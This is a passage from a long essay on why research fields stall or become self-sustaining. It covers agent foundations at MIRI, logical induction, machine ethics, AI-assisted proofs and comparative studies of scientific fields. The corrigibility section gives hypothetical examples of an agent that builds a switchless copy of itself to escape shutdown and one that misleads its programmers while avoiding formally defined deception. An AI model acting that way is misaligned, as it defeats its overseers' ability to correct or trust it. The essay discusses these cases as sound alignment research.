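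Language models have since become much more capable, and researchers now ask whether they can recognise a moral problem in addition to answering questions about one. In 2025 Daniel Kilov and colleagues compared six leading models with philosophers and with people untrained in philosophy. The models generally did better than the untrained people on standard examples, which make the moral issue obvious. When the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. MedEthEx had left the task of picking out the relevant facts to its users. In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that researchers should also test whether a model gives a good answer for good reasons or only imitates one.

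The AI safety and AI ethics researchers who took up the field's questions seldom work with each other. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, and about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for most of the links between them. The study doesn't cover earlier years, so it can't show whether the two communities were once closer.

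## Agent foundations, 2014 to today: has it stalled?

Agent foundations is mathematical research on agents, meaning systems that choose actions to reach goals. Its researchers want a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, reason about themselves and may build more capable successors. They hope it will help engineers make very capable AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Muehlhauser and Helm had worked. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, but the research has continued elsewhere on a small scale.

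### Theory before engineering

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It made agent foundations a main focus in 2013, according to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update.

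Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out the agenda. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists a supporting paper for each of its six topics:

| Topic | Question |
|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How can an agent learn about a world that contains it? |
| Decision theory | How should an agent work out what would happen if it acted differently? |
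| Logical uncertainty | How should it reason about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out? |
| Vingean reflection | How can it reason about a successor smarter than itself? |
| Corrigibility | How can programmers build an agent that lets them correct it or switch it off? |
| Value learning | How can an agent learn what people want? |

Soares and Fallenstein thought that testing alone could never make a very capable system trustworthy. They cited an experiment in which an evolutionary program that had to design an oscillator instead turned the tracks of its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. They expected smarter systems to find stranger solutions, so they wanted engineers to know exactly what problem a system solves and why its method should work.

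Soares and Fallenstein used chess to explain what they meant by a foundation. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess because the moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of moves and replies. No computer can finish that search, but it defines what programmers' shortcuts are meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted something similar for general intelligence. They admitted that engineers often build things before anyone has a theory of them, but thought that too dangerous in this case.

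### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an AI may act only after proving that the action is safe. Its proofs use a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that can express ordinary arithmetic. The AI is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. It cannot check each of the successor's future choices, because a successor whose every move it could predict would not be smarter. It needs a general argument instead: the successor will act only on proofs in T, and whatever T proves is true, so everything the successor does will be safe.

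The trouble is the claim that whatever T proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when T already proves S itself. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". Make a larger system, T*, by adding the axiom "S is false". T* can then prove that T does not prove S.
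2. T fails to prove S exactly when adding "S is false" to T causes no contradiction. T* has therefore proved that T* is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, T* must be inconsistent. So adding "S is false" to T does cause a contradiction, which means that T proves S.

Let S be the statement "shutting off the reactor's coolant is safe". To approve its successor by the general argument, the first system must prove that if T proves S, then S is true, and must prove the equivalent for every other action. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. A system with sound axioms therefore cannot complete the argument. Soares and Fallenstein call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

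The first system can still approve a successor that uses a weaker logic. Let T₁ be T plus an axiom scheme stating that whatever T proves is true, and let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way. A system that uses T₂ can trust a successor that uses T₁, which can trust one that uses T. After these two handovers, no extra axioms remain. Each generation also uses a weaker logic than the one before it, whereas a designer wants the logic to get stronger.

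Researchers had found partial solutions in toy models by 2014. Similar problems had already appeared in early attempts to combine probability with logic, which suggests that the obstacle is not just an artefact of formal logic. This matters because, as Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged, a practical agent would reason mostly with probabilities and rarely with proofs.

### Logical induction

Standard probability theory assumes that reasoners know every consequence of what they believe, so anyone who knows the definition of π should be certain of its trillion-trillionth digit. A sensible person who has not calculated that digit would give each of the ten possible values a probability of 10 per cent, but the standard theory does not explain why that is reasonable or how the probabilities should change after a partial calculation.

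Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed an answer in *Logical Induction* (2016), using an imaginary market. Each day the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as a probability. A separate process gradually proves more sentences.

A *trader* is a sequence of strategies, one for each day, for buying and selling at the going prices. It exploits the market if its possible profit grows without limit while its possible loss never exceeds some fixed amount. The short companion paper *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the *logical induction criterion*, which a market meets if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Efficiently computable" means that the time to work out a day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power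 of the number of days so far.

Suppose that each day the market prices a new sentence at 60 cents and its negation at 55. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.15. Exactly one of the two is true, so the trader will owe a dollar and keep 15 cents. After 1,000 days the profit is $150, and it grows without limit. A market that meets the criterion must therefore bring the combined price of a sentence and its negation ever closer to a dollar. Other traders profit from other mistakes, including prices that don't reflect a pattern in which sentences turn out to be true.

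Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. Their construction requires each trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change, so a trader who buys at 30 cents and sells at 70 must do neither at some price in between. The program can therefore find prices at which any single trader makes no trades. It combines the orders of traders from a list of all efficient traders into those of one "supertrader", adding more traders each day. It then sets prices at which the supertrader makes no trades, which ensures that no trader on the list can exploit the market.

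Many desirable properties follow from this one criterion. The market comes to assign well-calibrated probabilities, and it learns to predict mathematical patterns long before they are proved. It also comes to trust its own future beliefs, which is close to what Löb's theorem rules out for agents that rely on proof.

Logical induction is the agenda's clearest success, since it replaced a vague goal with a precise criterion that an algorithm provably satisfies. But the guarantees concern the long run, so an algorithm can satisfy the criterion and still be badly wrong for its first million steps. The algorithm used in the proof is also far too slow for practical use. And it only forms beliefs, so how an agent should use them to choose an action or approve a successor remains open.

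### Later ideas

Choosing an action is harder when other agents can predict it. If an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the two must make the same move, and both would do better by cooperating. Ordinary causal reasoning still recommends betrayal because it holds the copy's move fixed. Under *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the procedure that both copies run.

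In 2018 Garrabrant and Abram Demski restated most of the agenda's problems as problems of *embedded agency*, where an agent is smaller than its world and made of the same material. Garrabrant later developed *finite factored sets*, a mathematical tool for inferring the order of events from how variables depend on one another.

Two lines of research developed mainly outside MIRI. Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator created *infra-Bayesianism*, in which an agent keeps a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. The Alignment Forum's *Agent Foundations* presents such theories as a possible way to reason about a world too large to consider in full. John Wentworth's work on *natural abstractions* explores the hypothesis that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, because the world's structure makes some summaries useful to almost anyone. If so, people might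 be able to find their own concepts inside an AI system.

### MIRI's change of strategy

In its first years the programme grew through workshops, where MIRI met mathematicians, some of whom it later hired. Open Philanthropy began to support MIRI in 2016, despite strong reservations about the research.

From 2017, MIRI's leaders put most of their effort into a different, engineering-heavy programme, while work on agent foundations continued. In November 2018 they announced that results would stay inside the institute unless someone deliberately decided to publish them, partly because they feared that some findings could speed up the development of dangerous AI. As a result, outsiders could not check or build on most of the new work.

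In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. His verdict covered the engineering programme, so it is weak evidence that agent foundations had failed. But agent foundations did not benefit from the change. According to MIRI, the agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and nobody tried to expand it. MIRI (2024) says in its end-of-year update that it scaled back its alignment research as a whole in late 2020 and 2021.

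Some of MIRI's staff had not expected the new language models of 2023 to be so impressive, or politicians and the public to be so willing to discuss human extinction. The institute made policy and public communication its main priorities. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the institute did so because its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development.

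MIRI's leaders thought the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed, but they did not claim to have found a mistake in the mathematics. One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI had more to offer through research in the medium to long term, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks that regulators could use.

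The team, the field's best-known group, left MIRI at the end of June 2024 after MIRI changed its priorities. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. When he wrote, he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not found new funding. He had spent much of his research time that year on the discussions that led to the decision, and then on applying for grants and jobs.

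### What exists in late 2026

Members of the former team kept working. Garrabrant was listed as a speaker at a conference in Berkeley two months later, and Sam Eisenstat published new research directions in July 2026. New posts and papers are steadily added to the *Agent Foundations* list on LessWrong, the website where much of the field publishes. Kosoy announced three linked papers on sequence prediction between April and September 2026. Wentworth's line of research led to a long write-up in September 2025 on "natural latents", concepts that stay stable when minds describe the world differently. Carnegie Mellon University hosted an agent foundations conference in 2025, and the organisers announced another for 2026.

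New organisations have appeared too. Alex Altair's group, Dovetail, has run fellowships since 2024. AIXI Labs announced itself in July 2026. It is named after AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. Soares and Fallenstein had criticised the model for treating the agent as separate from its environment. The lab's staff want to find provable safety measures for such agents and adapt the best of them to systems based on language models. In a job advertisement, AIXI Labs describes a core team of three, including Hutter, and offers salaries of £120,000 to £160,000.

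The field's main meeting place is ILIAD, a yearly conference in Berkeley on mathematical approaches to alignment. Its organisers expected more than 100 people at the first one, in August 2024, and again in 2025, and planned for 150 to 200 in August 2026. Tickets are free, so the conference depends on donors. Agent foundations is only one of several topics on the programme.

Iliad, the organisation behind the conferences, scheduled intensive courses for April, August and November 2026 and selects applicants by estimated mathematical strength. Its organiser, Gietelink Oldenziel, says it has also announced three new groups of fellows. These programmes give newcomers a way into the field that barely existed when MIRI employed most of the specialists.

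The best figures for the field's size are rough. They come from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which is based on about two hours of work per research direction. The review lists 10 papers for agent foundations in the narrow sense, 10 for natural abstractions, 6 for Kosoy's agenda and 4 for work on agents that build successors, or 30 in total if no paper appears twice. It estimates that three full-time researchers work on Kosoy's agenda and between one and ten on natural abstractions. It gives no headcount for agent foundations in the narrow sense, but names at least eight people. The total is probably a few dozen people at most. By comparison, the review lists 44 papers and 50 to 100 people for a single technique in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

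### Is it self-sustaining?

Snodin and Kinniment's definition of a self-sustaining field starts with steady funding from varied sources. Agent foundations has more sources than it had in 2014. Kosoy's agenda has received money from two British public bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and from two philanthropic funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). But all this funding is fairly recent, and losing one or two of these funders would still do a lot of damage.

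Public funders favour work with links to established mathematics. The AI Security Institute's call for alignment research includes learning theory, the study of when a system can generalise from examples. One of the institute's researchers, Edmund Lau, took part in a University of Sydney programme for mathematicians in November 2025. Kosoy's work on what an agent can provably learn fits well under learning theory, but decision theory for agents with exact copies fits less well.

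The definition also requires many groups that regularly apply for money. Agent foundations has perhaps half a dozen. Some have only two or three members, so one person leaving could end a line of research.

Agent foundations does worst on the last requirement, a clear identity. Altair, who runs one of the new groups, subtitled his essay *Agent foundations* (2025) "not really math, not really science". Scientists can check a theory against observations, and mathematicians only need their theorems to follow from their axioms. Researchers in agent foundations want theorems that are true of future AI systems, which nobody can yet observe. A correct proof may therefore be irrelevant to those systems, and researchers have no agreed test for whether it is.

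They also disagree about whether to look for such a test in experiments. Fernand0 titled one instalment of the 2026 series *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations* "'AF needs empirical grounding' is a meaningless valley of compromise", and introduces the series as thoughts on what the field could be "if it turns out to be something". Conitzer, from a sympathetic group at Carnegie Mellon, asks in the slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* whether "agents" are a good abstraction at all, and whether researchers move too easily between theories of superintelligence and today's language models.

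AI developers have made little use of the results of agent foundations, and train and monitor their models with methods from machine learning. This does not settle whether the field has stalled, because its agenda was meant for later and more powerful systems. But it does leave the field without customers who might pay for the work or complain when it fails.

Agent foundations has therefore stalled in the sense used here. By most of these measures it is no closer to supporting itself than it was in 2020, but people have not abandoned it. The best evidence of its strength is that it survived MIRI's exit. Unlike von Foerster's laboratory, MIRI had successors, and within two years of its decision to leave, several new groups were training researchers.

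The wider mathematical study of alignment is growing faster. In August 2026, Roth began teaching a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania called *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*. Its topics include combining the preferences of people who disagree, debates between AI systems, and agents that allow people to switch them off. The last is close to MIRI's work on corrigibility, but the course outline omits the Löbian obstacle and logical induction. Students could learn a good deal of alignment theory there without studying most of the 2014 agenda.

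Two new institutes are also pursuing alignment theory. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, based in the San Francisco Bay Area. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan started the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Adam Tauman Kalai, formerly of OpenAI's safety staff. Like Soares and Fallenstein, RESI's founders argue that testing can find failures but cannot rule them out. They take cryptography as their example, where codes were repeatedly broken and patched until researchers defined security precisely and designed methods that met the definition.

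### When proofs are cheap

AI systems can now do much of the work that MIRI once hired mathematicians to do. Twenty-five Fields medallists wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration posted by Tao (2026), that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. Braverman (2026) notes in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that the results since then include a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. If a shortage of proofs was holding agent foundations back, the stall should now end quickly.

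Researchers in the field have seen less benefit so far. A thread that opened in March 2026, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, includes a reply from a colleague of David Lorell, who works with Wentworth on natural abstractions. Lorell tried to delegate work to language models at least once a day. They were good at finding known facts, and sometimes combined a few into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", producing sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense. Asked about newer models, Lorell's side replied that they were better at what earlier ones already did fairly well, and that it was too early to judge the rest. This is the experience of one small team, and models have improved since.

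Mathematicians in other areas report a similar imbalance. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimated in October that AI had raised his output by about 50 per cent. It could often do in minutes what used to take him hours, but it was still poor at other parts of the work, from thinking of theorems to reorganising an argument more clearly. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) argues that the value of mathematics lies more in concepts and understanding than in theorems. Braverman thinks people should keep deciding which mathematics is worth doing.

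Progress on the 2014 agenda depends unusually heavily on finding the right concepts. Perceptron researchers had a precisely stated problem, whereas Soares and Fallenstein mostly posed questions such as how agents can "reliably reason about agents which are smarter than themselves". A theorem prover cannot settle such a question until somebody turns it into a mathematical statement. The crucial step in logical induction was finding a criterion that implied the other desired properties.

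A computer-checked proof cannot show that the definitions it uses are the right ones. Suppose a researcher defines a corrigible agent as one that never interferes with its off switch, and an AI system proves that a certain design meets the definition. The agent might still build a copy of itself with no switch. Soares and Fallenstein similarly warned that an agent penalised for deception could avoid whatever its programmers had formally defined as deception and still mislead them. They also thought it risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task was. AI provers weaken this objection for proofs, since a simple program can check them, but it still applies to definitions.

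Making proofs easier to produce could still help people find better definitions, because they could discard bad ones sooner. A researcher could propose a definition and have AI agents search for counterexamples the same day. RESI intends to use AI agents to test definitions this way, as well as to write and check proofs.

Resolution, a safety start-up, has shown how much the cost of careful mathematics has fallen. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478* how one of its researchers worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan for turning a known theorem of geometry into a form that a computer can check. The agents then carried out the plan in about a week, writing some 600,000 lines of code at an estimated cost of $135,000. The theorem underlies singular learning theory, which relates how a neural network generalises to the geometry of its possible errors. Resolution has used the result to extend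 parts of that theory. But the plan followed existing literature closely, so the agents did not have to decide what was worth proving.

Tsimerman told Be Giant that "we don't have the right ideas yet" for making superintelligence safe (*Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*). His institute's first full research semester begins in January 2027, and RESI has not yet settled on topics for its working groups.

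## What systematic comparisons of research fields have found

Agent foundations has few funders, few permanent posts and no agreed test of its results. Its history alone cannot show which of these holds it back, but comparisons across many fields might. Researchers have made such comparisons by coding the histories of fields as data, mapping who works with whom, and building a sociological theory from case studies.

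### Ten technology fields and 29 factors

Snodin and Kinniment compared ten fields: AI, clean meat, DNA nanotechnology, fusion power, genetic circuits, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries, atomically precise manufacturing (Drexler's goal), and "strategies for engineered negligible senescence", a programme to repair the bodily damage that comes with age.

They answered 29 yes-or-no questions about each field for each year, mostly from 1920 to 2020. One was whether the field had more than $1 million a year, in 1990 prices, from funders who accepted a real risk of failure. Others were whether a physical prototype could do at least part of what the finished technology would do, whether about five researchers were in regular contact, and whether the field had avoided hostility from mainstream scientists.

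They also judged when each field began and when it became self-sustaining. Eight fields became self-sustaining, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years (median 18). Genetic circuits (engineered networks of genes inside cells) took 5 years, and clean meat took 63. Atomically precise manufacturing and engineered negligible senescence had not become self-sustaining, though one had existed for 31 years and the other for 40.

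The *factor count* is the number of questions answered "yes" in a given year. Fields with a count of 13 or less were very unlikely to be self-sustaining, and fields with 19 or more were very likely to be. Snodin tentatively suggests that a field is unlikely to become self-sustaining the following year if its count is below 13, and may well do so if its count is above 20. A field is less likely to become self-sustaining if it has already had a high count for many years without doing so.

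In the 20 years before they became self-sustaining, most of the eight successful fields gained risk-tolerant funding, practical designs, prototypes, a network of researchers, a sense that the technology was possible and important, and often a famous paper. Many succeeded without a prestigious advocate, international competition or much public awareness.

Risk-tolerant funding was not enough for a field to succeed. All eight successful fields had it beforehand, some for more than ten years, but the two unsuccessful fields also had it for a decade or more. The threshold for counting a field as funded was low, at roughly $2 million a year in recent prices, so the result does not show what much larger sums would have done.

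The unsuccessful fields, unlike all the others, had no prototypes and faced opposition from mainstream scientists. Two failures are too few to show whether either problem was a cause. Scientists may have opposed these fields because there were no prototypes, and Snodin points out that a missing prototype may simply mean that the goal is ambitious and far away.

The data have other weaknesses, which Snodin acknowledges. The same person coded a field's factors and chose the year it became self-sustaining. If several years were plausible, that person might have favoured one in which many factors switched on, making the factors look more predictive than they are. Snodin checked how closely factor counts from up to 30 years before or after matched the chosen year, and found that the match spiked suspiciously at the chosen year itself. Real turning points, such as Shor's algorithm, could also produce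 a spike.

Coders usually spent only 10 to 20 hours on a field, and often recorded "no" when they found no evidence. Three of the factors, including funding and a network of researchers, are also nearly part of the definition of a self-sustaining field. The relationship between the factor count and success held when Snodin dropped three fields at random or shifted the dates by a few years. Those checks make it less likely that the result depends on one field or one date, but they cannot correct coders' mistakes.

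### Who writes with whom

Bettencourt and Kaiser used a measure that requires less judgement. They drew each field as a network of authors, with a link between any two who had written a paper together, and tracked the share of links or authors in the largest connected group. In most of the established sciences covered by *Who is the best connected scientist?*, that group contains 80 or 90 per cent of authors.

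Suppose ten people work on a subject in three laboratories, one with four people and two with three. Each person has written with everyone else in their own laboratory and nobody outside it. The network has 12 links, and the largest connected group contains 40 per cent of the authors. If someone in the first laboratory writes a paper with someone in the second, that share rises to 70 per cent. If someone in the second then writes one with someone in the third, it rises to 100 per cent, although the network has only 14 links.

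A field can come together quite suddenly. In their later study, Bettencourt and Kaiser found that when this happens, fields look like beads on a string, with tight clusters joined by a few people. They had earlier suggested that postdoctoral researchers make many of these connections because they move to a new institution every few years.

Bettencourt and Kaiser also measured how the number of links grows with the number of authors, using the formula links = A × authors^α, where A and α are constants for each field. If α is 1, authors have the same number of co-authors on average however large the field gets. If α is above 1, the network becomes denser, and each doubling of the field multiplies the links per author by 2^(α − 1):

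| Field | α | Change in links per author when the field doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | +30% |
| String theory | 1.36 | +28% |
| Quantum computing | 1.21 | +16% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | +13% |
| Scrapie and prions | 1.12 | +9% |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | +4% |
| Cold fusion | 0.99 | −1% |

Cold fusion never formed a large connected group. H5N1 influenza research was close to the borderline, which Bettencourt and Kaiser attributed to its origins in public alarm rather than in new concepts or techniques. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur wrote in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, the published version of the study, that "pathological" fields seem never to make the transition to a large connected group. But cold fusion was the only such field in their sample, and all nine fields in the 2015 study, including H5N1 influenza,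 made the transition.

*Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (Citron and Way, 2018) is a much larger test and gives reason for caution. It used software to sort 189,000 physics papers into 50 topics by their wording. In 22 topics, the authors formed a dense connected group. In 17 they formed only a loose one, with long chains between people, and in 9 they formed hardly any large group. Several of these were ordinary areas of physics, such as the mechanical properties of materials, and some formed dense groups in a database with better coverage of experimental work.

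Citron and Way warn that a field may be well established even if its collaboration network is not, because laboratories in some subjects rarely work together. The warning would also apply to agent foundations, where one or two people can write an important paper.

The method also treats every collaboration as permanent. When Citron and Way deleted links that authors had not renewed within two or five years, some large groups formed more slowly, never formed or began to break up. A map with permanent links can show when a field came together, but not a later break-up like that of cybernetics.

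### Growth, collapse and citations

A rapid increase in papers is weak evidence that a field will last. Ackermann (2006), in *Failed information epidemics*, discusses cold fusion and polywater, a supposed new form of water. Publication on both surged, then died out when other scientists could not confirm the original discoveries.

A slow decline is also hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues analysed only 72 of the 175 fields in their collection. They left out fields with less than ten years of activity, more than one peak, or a peak too close to the start or end of the records. After they adjusted for how long each field's rise and fall lasted, a single curve described the field's share of all papers for 66 of the 72.

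The curve rises steeply and falls slowly. A field's share is about 1 per cent of its maximum two units of adjusted time before the peak, and still about 32 per cent two units after it. A long tail is therefore normal and does not mean a field is stalling. The curve cannot predict a revival, because the analysis would have excluded any field with two waves of interest, such as neural networks.

Singh and colleagues also found that a field's earliest papers averaged two authors, compared with 4.5 late in its decline, and that early authors had worked in more fields than later ones. Small teams of people from different disciplines are typical of a young field, so they are not in themselves a weakness of agent foundations or early machine ethics.

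Few research topics grow rapidly. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) tracked the number of papers on each topic in PubMed, a database of about 40 million biomedical records, to test a tool for detecting emerging topics. Over three years, only 1.4 per cent of topics tripled in size and reached 100 papers a year, while 9.4 per cent shrank by at least 30 per cent. The typical topic grew by 18 per cent. These topics are narrower than research fields, but the figures suggest that funders should not treat a few years of slow growth as evidence of a stall.

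Citations can show whether separate groups have begun to use the same ideas. In *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026) looked at which older papers authors cite together. If some authors cite only physics papers and others only biology papers, the cited papers form two clusters, which merge when authors start to cite both. They found that clusters merged in string theory in the mid-1980s and in two recent fields that study networks.

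In one of the recent fields, graph representation learning, the clusters began to separate again in 2022. Nakajima and colleagues interpret this as specialisation after the field had formed. A similar separation accompanied the decline of cybernetics, so the pattern is hard to interpret without knowing how the groups were doing. The three fields that Nakajima and colleagues studied were all successful, and they identified the pattern in retrospect.

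New journals are a rough sign that a field has an institutional home. *Mapping the changing structure of science through diachronic periodical embeddings* (2025) describes how the journals in a maturing subject come to resemble one another, as happened after doctors identified AIDS in the 1980s. The same method identifies systems research as an emerging topic of the 1970s. American cyberneticians lost control of their own journal in that decade, despite the demand for journals in neighbouring subjects.

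The best evidence on collapse comes from biomedicine. In *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023) traced citations to 28,504 subfields and identified 4,480 that suddenly lost attention. They also measured how far each subfield's ideas had spread beyond its authors and their collaborators. Subfields whose ideas had spread unusually little had about 74 per cent higher odds of collapse than those whose ideas had spread unusually far.

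Their main example is research on regenerating heart muscle with stem cells. Early papers by Piero Anversa's group received a huge number of citations, mostly from people close to the group. Other laboratories could not reproduce the results, and journals eventually retracted more than 30 papers.

Bettencourt and Kaiser associate close collaboration with success. Kang and colleagues' finding appears to contradict this, but both can be true if a healthy field needs links among its own groups as well as readers outside the field. If machine ethicists formed inward-looking clusters, as Tolmeijer and colleagues suspect, their field would have fallen short in both respects.

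Kang and colleagues also found that funding usually outlasted attention. Papers in more than 80 per cent of the collapsed subfields still acknowledged new grants after the collapse, with a median of six, and funding fell more slowly than it had risen. This is evidence that losing funding is not the usual cause of collapse, at least in biomedicine. A field with only one or two sponsors, like von Foerster's, is more vulnerable to funding cuts.

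### A theory of intellectual movements

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, compared new schools of thought to social movements. In their theory, such a movement is an organised attempt to change what other scholars think or do, so it has to compete for posts, money and attention. Muehlhauser's interview with Frickel lists four propositions, which can be restated as conditions to test:

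| Condition | How to test it | Evidence from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| A movement is more likely to arise if high-status scholars are unhappy with the mainstream | Record the founders' positions and complaints before the movement began | Drexler was not an established chemist, so high status is not essential |
| It is more likely to succeed if it has access to money, jobs, equipment and prestige | Compare movements with similar ideas but different resources | Generous Soviet funding did not give cybernetics a theory of planning |
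| It is more likely to succeed if members have regular contact with possible recruits | Count students and courses before the movement grew | AI laboratories trained the founders of new groups; von Foerster's did almost no teaching in its first decade |
| Its success depends on presenting its ideas in terms that matter to others in the field | Compare how outsiders responded to different presentations | Shor addressed problems people already cared about; Drexler's supporters alienated chemists |

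A fair test would need to measure success separately from the conditions. If a researcher counts university posts as a resource and also as a sign of success, the theory will seem right whatever happens.

Muehlhauser presents the propositions as a starting point rather than the result of a comprehensive analysis. In the same interview, Frickel acknowledged that case studies cannot produce general conclusions and called for comparisons across disciplines and countries. By 2014 he had not found a way to identify and code movements systematically.

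Snodin and Kinniment's dataset, which is only a partial test, supports the emphasis on resources and networks. It gives less support to the emphasis on prestige, since many fields became self-sustaining without a prestigious advocate. Neither Frickel's conditions nor a list of supporters would explain why Widrow stopped working on neural networks, because he had a post, students and money but could not train a second layer.

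### Bioethics and the gap doctors left

Bioethics met most of Frickel and Gross's conditions and became self-sustaining within about a decade. American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics. In the 1960s, heart transplants and other new treatments raised difficult questions. Scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left men with syphilis untreated, added to the pressure for answers. According to Open Philanthropy, most of the medical profession saw these questions as a distraction.

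Theologians and philosophers took up bioethical questions full-time. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the early money for the Hastings Center, which hired researchers, ran workshops and invited visiting scholars. The Kennedy Foundation paid for programmes at Harvard and the University of Wisconsin, and for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which built a library and edited an encyclopedia. These and other early funders spent an estimated $10–20 million, mostly on what Open Philanthropy calls "the obvious things" for building a field.

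The money paid for people to work in the field and write texts just as institutions began to need both. Staff at the Kennedy Institute wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which sets out four principles for analysing cases: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. It was the only textbook when medical schools began to require courses in the subject, and it gave students and hospital committees a shared method. The first three principles match the duties that MedEthEx later scored.

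Hospitals then created a steady demand for the work. In a 1983 survey of more than 400 large hospitals, 4.3 per cent had an ethics committee. A presidential commission published a model law for setting them up, and by 1985 the figure was 60 per cent. In 1988 the main body that accredits American hospitals began requiring them to have a committee or something equivalent.

Robert Baker, whose history Open Philanthropy quotes at length, argues that the gap in professional control of medical ethics mattered more than the new technology. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles. European doctors faced the same new treatments, but their professional bodies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there had less influence. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for example, negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal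 authorities without giving bioethicists any major role.

The European comparison strengthens Baker's explanation by showing that new technology alone was not enough. But it does not separate the effect of the gap from that of American philanthropy, since the United States had both. Doctors also resented the newcomers, which suggests that a field can survive hostility from a neighbouring profession if courts, governments and hospitals want its help. Drexler's supporters were in a weaker position because chemists already occupied the neighbouring territory and nobody outside the field urgently needed a design for an assembler.

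### The cases side by side

| Field | Funding | Shared method | Institutional home | Results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | Foundations and governments; much of it gone by the 1970s | None | A few programmes, most of which closed when their founders left | Useful theory of feedback and regulation | Fragmentation and absorption |
| Perceptrons, to 1970 | Modest military grants | A learning rule for one layer | Three main groups, no departments | Simple pattern recognition | Dormancy, then revival |
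| British AI, 1973–83 | Cut, then restored | LISP and Prolog | A department in Edinburgh | An assembly robot and programming tools | Recovery |
| Molecular manufacturing | Mostly private donors | Simulations that few chemists needed | A small institute | Detailed designs, no assembler | Redefinition; original programme stalled |
| Artificial life | Few figures available | Several tools, no common standard | A society, journal and yearly conference | Striking experiments, main problem unsolved | Small but lasting |
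| Machine ethics | Few figures available | None, and no benchmark | Few known dedicated posts | Dozens of small prototypes | Small; other fields took up its questions |
| Agent foundations | Several funders, most of them recent | Mathematics, but no agreed test of relevance | Small groups and a yearly conference | Logical induction, little practical use | Stalled but active |
| Quantum computing, 1996 | Government interest growing quickly | Quantum algorithms and error correction | Regular workshops | Fast factoring and a first logic gate | Self-sustaining |
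| Bioethics, by the 1980s | $10–20 million from early funders | Four principles and a common textbook | Two institutes, then medical schools | Influence on laws, courts and hospitals | Self-sustaining |

The histories, the ten-field dataset and the biomedical study all indicate that money alone does not sustain a field, and that results other people can use are valuable. Examples of such results are the prototypes in Snodin and Kinniment's data, the links between laboratories in the co-authorship maps, and a textbook in bioethics.

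The evidence on institutional homes is less consistent, but they seem to help fields survive more than they help them grow. Edinburgh's department helped British AI survive a funding cut. Artificial life has had a journal and regular conferences for decades without growing much, while quantum computing became self-sustaining when it had little more than its own workshops.

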